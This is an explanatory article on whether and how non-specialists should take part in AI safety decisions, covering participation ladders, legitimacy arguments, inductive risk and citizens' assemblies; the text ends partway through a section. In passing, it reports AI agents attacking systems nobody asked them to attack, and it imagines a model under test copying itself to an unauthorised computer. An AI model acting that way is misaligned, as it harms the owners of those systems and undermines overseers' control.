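# Public participation in AI safety decisions and the choice of who takes part in expert meetings

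## What does it mean to include non-specialists in AI safety decisions?

Public participation in AI safety decisions means involving people without technical training in choices about how developers test, restrict and release AI systems. Developers, governments and small groups of invited specialists make most of these choices today, though they affect everyone. Proposals for wider involvement range from publishing more information to giving randomly selected residents a vote.

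A research institute plans a two-day workshop on whether a developer can safely release a new model. In tests, the model gave more help than expected to a researcher posing as a bioterrorist, and specialists disagree about how much that matters. The organiser can open registration to anyone or draw up a guest list. Open registration would let people who will have to live with the result, such as a nurse or a union official, hear the argument and object to it. But the specialists would spend part of the two days explaining terms, and one person might talk over everybody throughout. The most telling evidence, the model's actual answers, is also an information hazard, meaning that spreading it could cause harm even though it is true. A guest list removes most of these problems, but it leaves the judgement to people who largely know each other, some of whom may work for companies that earn money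 from releasing models.

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. AI alignment is the part of this work concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. A non-specialist is a person who has no technical training in AI but may know a lot about another subject that matters to the decision. For example, a virologist at the workshop could be a non-specialist and also the only person present who can tell whether the model's instructions would work. Deliberation is discussion in which participants hear information, exchange reasons and may change their minds before they reach a conclusion, unlike an opinion poll, where people answer without hearing one another.

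### Presence, transparency and influence

An organiser who promises to include people may be offering them a place in the discussion (presence), a way to find out what the decision-makers chose and why (transparency), or the power to change the outcome (influence). People often get some of these without the others.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Attending gave nobody a say over when a company releases a model, or access to the internal tests behind the release. Nighat Dad, who served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few developers, and the states where they are based, can apply "the brakes". The UN can review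 the panel and the dialogue in 2027 or 2028 and might strengthen them, so participants may gain some influence later.

An outside audit gives readers transparency without the other two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains a promise that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, will publish the results of its risk assessments of the company. Anyone can read them, but readers take no part in the assessment and can't change what Anthropic does next. The transparency is also partial. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything itself because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A member of the public might accept secrecy about weapons but see no reason to accept it about trade secrets.

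People can also influence decisions made in meetings they neither attend nor can observe. Residents across the United States have opposed the building of data centres in their communities. On 29 September 2026 President Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies, and afterwards told reporters that the executives had agreed to answer this opposition by giving more money to local schools or by reducing energy costs. The Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) names executives and politicians among the guests, but no residents. If Trump's account is right, the residents influenced the companies without being there. The only evidence is his word, and the concession is about where data centres are built, not whether models are safe. Still, people can affect decisions through protest, votes and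 purchases, so anyone arguing for opening the meeting has to show what attendance would add.

### A scale for influence

The standard way of grading influence comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on federal urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969, with examples from urban renewal and anti-poverty schemes. She called the bottom two of the ladder's eight rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The right-hand column below applies each rung to the imagined workshop.

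| Rung | What happens | At the release workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on a powerless committee in order to claim their support | The developer names a public panel, never consults it and cites it in the press release |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat objections as a fault in the people who object | Staff hold a session to calm people's fears about AI |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell people what is happening and offer no channel for reply | The developer publishes a summary of the tests |
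| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | The developer surveys the public about which risks worry them |
| 5. Placation | Officials give a few people seats and keep the right to overrule them | Two residents attend and advise, and the developer decides |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share the decision under agreed rules | A joint board has to approve the release |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold a majority or a veto over a defined matter | Residents can block release on stated grounds |
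| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A body that citizens govern decides on release |

The ladder is most useful for testing vague claims of having "engaged the public". For example, several developers have run public input exercises. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, a report of a talk by the organisation's Claudia Chwalisz, complains that the companies set the agenda and that the results do not bind them. That would put the exercises on the fourth or fifth rung, however large or careful they were. DemNext campaigns for deliberative democracy and so is hardly neutral, but anyone can check whether a result binds a company.

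Arnstein admitted that her rungs were a simplification, and that a realistic ladder might have 150 of them. The ladder also needs care when applied to AI. Higher rungs naturally seem better in the poor neighbourhoods she wrote about, where residents knew their own streets better than the planners did. It is less obvious that residents should control a test whose details could help someone make a weapon. The ladder also doesn't measure the quality of discussion. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) separates participatory democracy, which aims for breadth through votes, surveys and public comments, from deliberative democracy, which aims for depth through structured discussion in smaller groups with trained moderators and access to experts. A snap referendum on releasing the model would rank high on Arnstein's ladder but involve almost no deliberation. A citizens' assembly,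 in which residents picked by lottery study a question and make recommendations, may deliberate for months and then have its recommendations ignored by the government.

### Which people, and in which forum

If the organiser sets aside two seats for non-specialists, they could go to members of the public, affected groups, organised civil society or experts from other fields. The public has a claim because everyone bears some of the risk. It is usually represented through sortition, which means choosing people by lottery and adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Affected groups are people who are hit harder than others by a particular decision, such as patients whose hospital will use the model or workers whose jobs it may replace. They know things about the consequences that a random sample probably won't. Organised civil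 society consists of charities, unions and campaign groups. They have staff, institutional memory and some ability to read a long technical document, but they speak for their members or their cause. Experts from other fields, such as the virologist, are invited for their knowledge and don't represent anyone.

These groups are poor substitutes for one another. Ter-Minassian describes how Brazil's legislators prepared an AI law through public hearings, seminars and recommendations from bodies such as the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, but convened no panel of ordinary citizens. It also remained unclear how much the contributions had changed the text. Conversely, an assembly of residents picked by lottery might include nobody who has ever worked in a laboratory. The word "stakeholder" does not distinguish between these groups. When Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called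 in June 2026 for safety frameworks to draw on "broad stakeholder input" (Fortune, 2026), he could have meant a random sample of citizens or a group of trade associations.

The case for including non-specialists also depends on the purpose of the gathering. A technical meeting is a workshop, conference or working group whose main purpose is to advance or assess AI safety research. It produces findings, such as that a safeguard fails under a certain attack. A policy body makes rules or advises those who make them. Examples include parliaments, regulators and the Geneva dialogue, which has no binding power. A public input exercise is any organised attempt to collect the views of people outside the deciding body, such as a survey or an assembly.

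Someone who cannot follow the statistics may add little to a session on how to score a test, but that is no reason to keep them out of a legislator's hearing, though the right to address a legislator does not include a right to attend a research seminar. A workshop on whether to release a model is harder to classify. It is run like a technical meeting, often by invitation, but participants have to consider both what the model can do and how much danger is acceptable in exchange for its benefits. Much of the disagreement over who should attend comes from treating these as one question, but specialists in machine learning have no special training in the second.

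### Who decides in 2026

AI developers make most decisions about the safety of their models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. Anthropic sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the US government a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The access is for federal agencies, so the public is involved only indirectly, through elections.

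In September, the developers proposed more outside scrutiny. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was alarmed by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access, of the kind employees have, so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models' alignment during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

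Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR staff had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

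How much this changes is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, whereas banks do not choose the supervisors their regulator appoints, and experts told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. Landemore and Tang (2026) add in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators who apply a company's own risk thresholds cannot reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states. In December, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the evaluators in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but judged that the developers were not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

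The evaluators give non-specialists only some transparency. Anthropic says an evaluator needs, among other things, expertise in assessing advanced models, which is reasonable for the job but rules most people out. Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he counted time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. However, the step he committed his company to was admitting more specialists.

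The White House accord of 29 September is similar. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside Trump and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company is to set up internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and other guests at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories expect their measures to give companies, customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This is a hope about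 how people will feel, and it does not clearly reach even the informing rung of Arnstein's ladder, since the reports go to a board committee. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without saying who would sit on it or how it would work.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further and asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* names five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. None of these requires consulting the public, but elected representatives would at least have to approve such a law, which was not true of the September pledges or the accord.

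## Why should non-specialists have a say, and on which decisions?

Supporters of wider participation rely on two arguments. The legitimacy argument is that people who bear a serious risk have a claim to take part in deciding whether to accept it, even if their participation does not improve the decision. The knowledge argument is that they should take part because their participation does improve it. If a developer's own staff turned out to make better release decisions than any wider group could, only the legitimacy argument would still apply.

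Both are often called "democratising AI", a phrase that also has other meanings. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider use of AI systems, wider participation in building them, wider sharing of the profits and wider influence over their governance. These can conflict. If the public wants to restrict access to some kinds of AI system, following its wishes on governance means fewer people can build with them. A company that lets anyone download and modify its model also hasn't given anyone a say in whether releasing it was safe. The arguments below concern governance.

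### The legitimacy argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Releasing an advanced model exposes people to a risk of serious harm, including people who never use it.
2. Anyone who exposes others to a risk of serious harm must be able to justify this to them.
3. Developers and specialists can't do so by showing that they have weighed the risk correctly, because reasonable people disagree about the correct weighing and nobody can prove the others wrong.
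4. Where proof is unavailable, a fair procedure in which the people at risk have a say can supply the justification.

The people at risk should therefore have a say.

The last two steps follow *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025), which is about the values and rules an AI system should follow rather than when to release it. If someone knew for certain that a rule was right, they could justify imposing it by giving the reasons for it. But people disagree about which considerations matter and how much. Philosophers also disagree about whether such questions have true answers, whether those answers are the same for everyone, and how anyone could find them. Steingrüber and Baum call the result a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill it by pointing out that everyone affected had a say.

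Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them first, which suggests that some risks may not need a justification of this kind. The usual reply is that the pedestrians had a say in the rules, since elected legislatures set speed limits and license drivers. The second step therefore still holds, but it supports the weaker conclusion that people have a claim to help set the general conditions on which developers may release models, rather than to take part in every release decision. At present developers write most of those conditions themselves.

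Another doubt is whether AI systems impose anything on people who could avoid them. Steingrüber and Baum think the legitimacy argument works best as a complaint about coercion, but that its supporters still have to show that an AI system's values can coerce its users and that this would be illegitimate. The argument is stronger for catastrophic risks to bystanders than for ordinary questions about how a chatbot should behave, because users who dislike a chatbot's manners can stop using it, but people who catch an engineered virus have no such choice.

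A vote can also leave a minority bearing a risk it rejected. If 60% of a citizens' assembly accepts a release and 40% rejects it, it's not obvious why losing the vote should reconcile the 40% to the risk. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept the result as fair.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent in a randomised experiment with 181 online workers. The topics were the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic over foreign workers. Some participants explored a display that paired other people's predicted opinions with recordings of their experiences. All participants then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display trusted the process more and rated it as more legitimate. This result is encouraging,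 although nobody's wages or safety depended on the decisions. Hearing about other people's lives also differs from having a vote, so the experiment supports exchanging experiences more than sharing power.

*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) also gives some evidence on power, from a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues with an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining to them how it worked did not have this effect. The participants may have valued the chance to speak, or they may have tried the alternatives and found nothing better.

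Wielinga and Buijsman use such findings to support their version of the legitimacy argument. They think that being heard by decision-makers who take your needs seriously matters even when it changes nothing, because it is part of being treated as an equal. They also draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no such power in return. An advantage of Young's argument is that it does not depend on how people feel. The experiments measure only whether people think a process is fair, and a developer could create that impression by running a good hearing after it had already decided to ignore the result. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore require decision-makers to give people's views due weight, but a survey of participants cannot establish whether decision-makers did so.

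### The knowledge argument

The knowledge argument is shorter:

1. A good decision about AI safety depends on some facts and values that AI specialists lack.
2. People outside the field can supply some of them.
3. There is a way of gathering this information that does more good than harm.

So the decision will be better if people outside the field take part.

The first two steps are hard to deny in particular cases. A nurse knows how many infected patients a ward can handle, which affects how much damage a biological attack would do. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) claims more generally that working with communities brings in local knowledge and leads to more effective and less harmful AI, but cautions that much depends on who takes part and in which decisions.

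City planning offers a more detailed test. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, asked residents of Montréal to judge images of streets. They agreed more about some easily visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and discussion narrowed some of their disagreements but did not remove them. Over two years, 30 community organisations also helped to build a set of 37,710 image comparisons, which Mushkani used to retrain an image generator. In 2,100 later judgements, residents preferred the retrained model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral in the other 1,100, just over half. The residents evidently had information that the original model lacked. But residents judge streets every day, whereas few people have any practice in judging whether an AI model's answer about viruses is dangerous.

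For the third step, supporters have to show that wider participation would work better than leaving decisions to specialists. Specialists may be biased in ways that hurt particular groups, and members of those groups would probably not vote to hurt themselves. Steingrüber and Baum point out that supporters still have to estimate how large that bias is and show that wider participation would avoid it. They also have to explain cases where people seem to vote against their own interests.

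A more ambitious version of the argument is that a large group is more likely to be right than a few specialists. Its supporters often cite Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently. A majority of three will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each member has only a 40% chance, a larger group is less likely to be right, with the majority correct about 35% of the time in a group of three and 2% in a group of 101.

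Real voters rarely meet these conditions, although theorists have shown that the theorem also holds under weaker ones. Steingrüber and Baum add that specialists could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. They also note that the theorem conflicts with the legitimacy argument. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, whereas the legitimacy argument starts from doubt about whether questions of value have one. Supporters can avoid the conflict by applying the theorem only to questions of fact, but on technical facts specialists are the people most likely to be right more than half the time.

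### The Hong–Page theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for including outsiders comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The political theorist Hélène Landemore has based much of her case for democracy on it. She and Audrey Tang want a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI.

In their model, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions. Each has a value, and exactly one, written x*, has the highest. A problem solver is a rule φ that takes any solution x and either stays there or moves to a better one, φ(x). Applying the same rule twice achieves nothing more than applying it once, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Hong and Page then assume that:

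- every solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point;
- at every solution except x*, at least one solver can find an improvement;
- one solver has a better average result than any other.

The proof also relies on less obvious conditions. No two solutions have the same value, and all solvers value them in the same way. The members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve on the solution. The supply of identical copies of each solver is unlimited. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁, with N at least as large as N₁, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the best N₁ solvers out of N drawn at random.

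*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this can happen, with three solvers and four solutions, of which d is the best.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

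Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.69 each, so solver 1 is the best individual. But a team of copies of solver 1 gets stuck at b whenever it starts at a or b. If solver 2 joins, the team can go from a to b to c to d, and it always finds the best solution. Page calls this effect superadditivity in *Making the Difference*.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is false as published, because Hong and Page left out the condition that every solution must have a different value. With this condition added, she considers it true but trivial. She imagines picking solvers by throwing a die, with a different solver for each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six solvers at least once, and by assumption a team that includes all six always succeeds. In 10,000 throws, the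 best solver will almost certainly come up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of that solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem thus compares all the solvers working together with one working alone. Page had recommended it to employers choosing two hundred staff from thousands of applicants, but job applicants are not identical copies of one another.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten solvers picked at random from a pool of 6,840 outperformed the pool's ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but teams she selected for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team, so she credited the success to randomness.

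Daniel Kuehn (2017) and Daniel Singer (2019) published replies that deal mainly with the simulation. Singer defends diversity as the explanation and argues that much depends on how one measures it. He has a point, since the measure Thompson took from Hong and Page treats the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same numbers.

The replies give less support to the theorem itself. Romaniega shows that, under its conditions, the random team always reaches the right answer unanimously, which committees usually don't do. He also proves a rival theorem without clones in which ability beats diversity, though he still counts diversity as one important factor among several. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and argues that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence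 of when.

The theorem is hard to apply to AI safety, even for someone who accepts it. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, "diversity" in the study meant different ways of approaching a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age. Sortition balances an assembly by traits such as age and region, but this may not bring in useful methods. The theorem also assumes that the solvers agree completely about which solutions are better, while people making a release decision disagree about exactly that. It therefore gives no reason to invite people for their values. At most, it supports inviting someone who can make progress where the specialists are stuck, such as the virologist at the release workshop, and an organiser is more likely to find that person by searching than by holding a lottery.

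### The case against wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

- Wider participation does not answer any real demand for legitimacy.
- It duplicates existing institutions.
- It consumes a lot of resources, and this leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, so it creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
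- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

The legitimacy objection depends on his view of when something needs democratic approval. Wielinga and Buijsman report that one of his conditions is a pervasive effect on people's lives, and that he argues AI never has one by itself because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant power. On this view, if a welfare agency uses software to detect fraud, citizens should hold the agency to account, and the software needs no separate vote. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines exist only because of their algorithms. His view also fits poorly with the case of a terrorist who gets help from a model, since a terrorist doesn't answer to any institution that voters could reform.

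A harder complaint to answer is that elected government already supplies legitimacy, so a citizens' assembly would duplicate its role and compete with it. Citizens can vote for a legislature and later remove it, but nobody outside an assembly can remove its members. If a legislature passes an AI law and an assembly then recommends something else, following the assembly would give a hundred or so people more power than millions of voters.

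One answer is that an election can't legitimize a decision that the government leaves to someone else, and the US government still leaves release decisions to the developers. People in other countries also bear the same risks but can't vote in American elections. Himmelreich would presumably reply that governments should do their job better, and he proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This might include a regulator that held public hearings before setting risk thresholds. Many of his opponents would be happy with that, so the dispute is partly about which institution should consult the public.

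Himmelreich observes that the most marginalised people often "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. An open consultation may therefore amplify people who already have influence. Wielinga and Buijsman largely accept this. They recommend paying participants and think it unfair to ask people for their views where they can't participate effectively. Payment makes up for lost wages, but it does little for someone who can't leave a sick parent for three days.

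Other critics doubt that the public is competent. Ter-Minassian sets out the argument, drawing partly on Étienne Klein's work, that scientific claims should be judged by evidence, not popularity, and that public debate about AI exaggerates both threats and promises. Supporters often reply that the public will judge only values, but people's votes also depend on their beliefs about facts. Someone who wrongly believes that a model has a 50% chance of causing a disaster will reject its release, whatever their values. Good briefings would help, but they give considerable influence to whoever writes them.

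Even supporters of public deliberation recognize that it can be too slow. Ter-Minassian notes that AI advances faster than democratic procedures can follow, and that some decisions can't wait. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a worldwide in-person assembly as the right answer if there were a few years to spare, but proposes an online consultation instead because there may not be. This objection is weaker for rules that people can agree on in advance. It is also weaker if developers slow down, as Amodei proposes.

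Information hazards set the firmest limit on public participation. An organiser can't show a hundred randomly chosen residents a model's instructions for making a weapon, but could tell them that specialists judged the instructions "partly usable". The residents may still deserve a say in how much danger is acceptable, but their decision would rest partly on trust in the specialists' choice of words.

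Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. The objections about competence and hazards do seem to hold for some parts of a safety decision, such as scoring a test of biological knowledge, so the question is whether the other parts can be separated from these.

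### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept hypotheses, which makes it hard to leave the facts to specialists and the values to everyone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

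Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can state a probability and leave the decision to others. In the release workshop, suppose specialists estimate a 1% chance that release would cause 100 units of harm, and release would bring 2 units of benefit. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than the benefit, so release passes. But if the public weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit, the weighted expected harm is 3, and release fails even though nobody has questioned the 1% estimate.

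| Weight on harm | Weighted expected harm at a 1% chance | Result | Chance at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Passes | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | Breaks even | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | Fails | about 0.67% |

Specialists supply the 1% estimate, but their training does not qualify them to choose the weight, just as a structural engineer's training does not qualify them to decide how much a town should spend on a bridge. The last column shows that the weight also affects what evidence is sufficient. At a weight of 3, specialists would have to show that the chance of an incident is below about 0.67%, so tests that were good enough at a weight of 1 may no longer be.

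The units should measure something that people can count separately from how much they mind it, such as lives or money. If the 100 units already include the public's dread of an attack, multiplying by 3 counts the dread twice. The public will also not agree on a single weight. Some people would choose 1 and others 10, so somebody has to pick an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning individual views into a group result.

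Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who says the chance is 1% has already accepted the hypothesis that it is 1% and not 3%. From 2000 onwards, the philosopher Heather Douglas developed this point and argued that judgements about error enter much earlier in research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out.

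Similarly, someone who tests a model for dangerous knowledge has to decide whether a half-correct answer counts as help. Suppose strict scoring gives an estimate of 0.8% and generous scoring gives 2.5%. Even at a weight of 1, release passes with the first estimate and fails with the second, so the choice of scoring method determines the outcome before anyone consults the public. Non-specialists can't do the scoring, but specialists can report both figures and explain which mistake each method is more likely to produce.

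Douglas thinks values may influence how much evidence a person demands, but may not take the place of evidence. For example, a developer can't lower the 1% figure because it wants the revenue, and an assembly can't raise it because its members dislike the developer.

### Dividing the work

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four tasks:

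- Stating values means deciding what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear to get it. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this, and their slowness does no harm.
- Diagnosing a technical incident requires speed, specialist knowledge and possibly hazardous information, so assemblies should leave it to specialists.
- Choosing an emergency response falls to officials, but they should act within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance.
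- Reviewing institutions means judging afterwards whether they kept to accepted norms, and this again suits an assembly.

For the release workshop, an assembly would set the weight and specialists would estimate the 1%, which seems right. But the boundaries are less clear than the list suggests. If a model under test copies itself to a computer it had no permission to use, specialists can establish what happened. Whether to treat this as a serious incident or a minor fault, however, depends partly on how bad it would be to overlook a real danger, so diagnosis involves inductive risk too.

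Limits on emergency action have to work in situations that nobody foresaw. An assembly might decide in January that officials may shut a model down for up to a week if it is helping an attacker. By June, hospitals may depend on that model. Narrow limits could then force a bad decision, while broad ones would leave the real choice to the officials. Whoever declares the emergency also controls when the special powers begin.

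Reviewing institutions, too, involves questions of fact as well as norms. An assembly can't judge whether officials acted reasonably without finding out what they knew at the time. Some of that information may be the same hazardous material that was a reason to exclude the assembly from the diagnosis. Without technical staff of its own, the assembly would depend on a summary from the people under review.

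The list also doesn't settle who decides which task a question belongs to. Publix, in an essay on democratising AI, warns about companies that present their decisions as purely technical. A developer that classifies a release decision as "diagnosis" can keep the public out without having to argue for it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) finds that most existing participation schemes leave out the question of whether anyone should use AI in a given area, such as child protection. Xiyue's first task could cover this question, but only if the assembly itself may raise it. An independent body would be a safer choice than the developer to sort the questions, but it would need both technical advice and public members, so it would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

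### Kinds of expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in a 2002 paper and their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), describe something more like a range than the two separate groups, specialists and non-specialists, discussed so far. At one end is knowledge that anyone can gain by reading, from facts printed on beer mats to research papers. Next is interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. People acquire it by talking to the field's members over a long period. At the other end is contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

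Collins tested this on himself. He had spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and he and one of them answered the same questions in writing. Most of the specialists who read the answers could not tell which were his.

Contributory expertise does not require a certificate. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists gave advice about the sheep but paid little attention to the farmers, who knew how the animals grazed and how the land varied. Collins and Evans count the farmers as experts whom the scientists failed to recognise. They dislike the phrase "lay expert" because someone with relevant expertise isn't lay. AIDS activists who taught themselves the science of drug trials are another well-known case.

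At the release workshop, a machine learning researcher has contributory expertise in models and perhaps beer-mat knowledge of viruses, while the virologist has the reverse. The nurse has contributory expertise in how a ward copes with an outbreak. If she can show that an incident would cause 300 units of harm rather than 100, the expected harm rises to 3 and release fails at a weight of 1. She would have changed the result by supplying a fact, even though she may be on the guest list as a member of the public. A journalist who has covered the field for ten years might have enough interactional expertise to notice when the two specialists mean different things by "risk".

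Collins and Evans still limit who counts as an expert. Interactional expertise takes long immersion, and a few weekends of briefings won't give it to assembly members. Ter-Minassian cites their book to support giving expert knowledge priority, which is fair for what Collins and Evans call the technical phase of a dispute. In the political phase, however, they give specialists no more authority than other citizens. On this view, a machine learning researcher who leads the workshop's session on test results would have one voice among many in the session on how much risk to accept.

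## What have citizens' assemblies and government consultations on AI done?

Governments have mostly consulted the public about AI either by asking a few dozen randomly selected residents to study a question over several weekends or by publishing a document for anyone to comment on. Both methods have produced many recommendations, but it is hard to find policies that clearly changed as a result.

### How a citizens' assembly works

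The idea of letting randomly chosen citizens make decisions goes back to ancient Athens, and governments have taken it up again since the 2010s, as Kyi, Gölz and colleagues recount in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Snohomish County, which lies north of Seattle and has more than 870,000 residents, held an assembly on AI in May and June 2026. (Americans usually call it a "civic assembly".) KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* describe it in detail, and it followed the usual steps:

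1. A public authority sets the question, which organisers call the remit. In Snohomish it was how the county should use AI in its services.
2. The organisers invite a large random sample of residents. Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.
3. Those who are willing to take part reply and give details such as their age, sex and neighbourhood.
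4. The organisers draw members from these volunteers by stratified lottery, the form of sortition that sets quotas for such traits.
5. In the learning phase, members hear from experts and question them. The Snohomish speakers included professors of law and IT, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town.
6. Members discuss the question in small groups, with facilitators who keep them on the subject and help quieter people to speak.
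7. Members draft recommendations, comment on one another's drafts and vote.
8. The authority responds, ideally by stating in writing which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

Organisers have a lot of influence over the fifth and sixth steps. One Snohomish speaker was the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company that works in government purchasing and sponsored Barrett and Greene's article. No county employee spoke. A councilmember had suggested sending IT staff, but the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, so members couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. Members also acted out scenes, including one in which a caller reports a heart attack to an AI phone operator that fails to recognise how serious it is. The exercise may well have helped people imagine the stakes, but it couldn't show them how often such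 systems fail.

### The limits of the lottery

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly do not reply. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered for its 110 places. Its lottery therefore chose among the roughly 6% who were willing to come.

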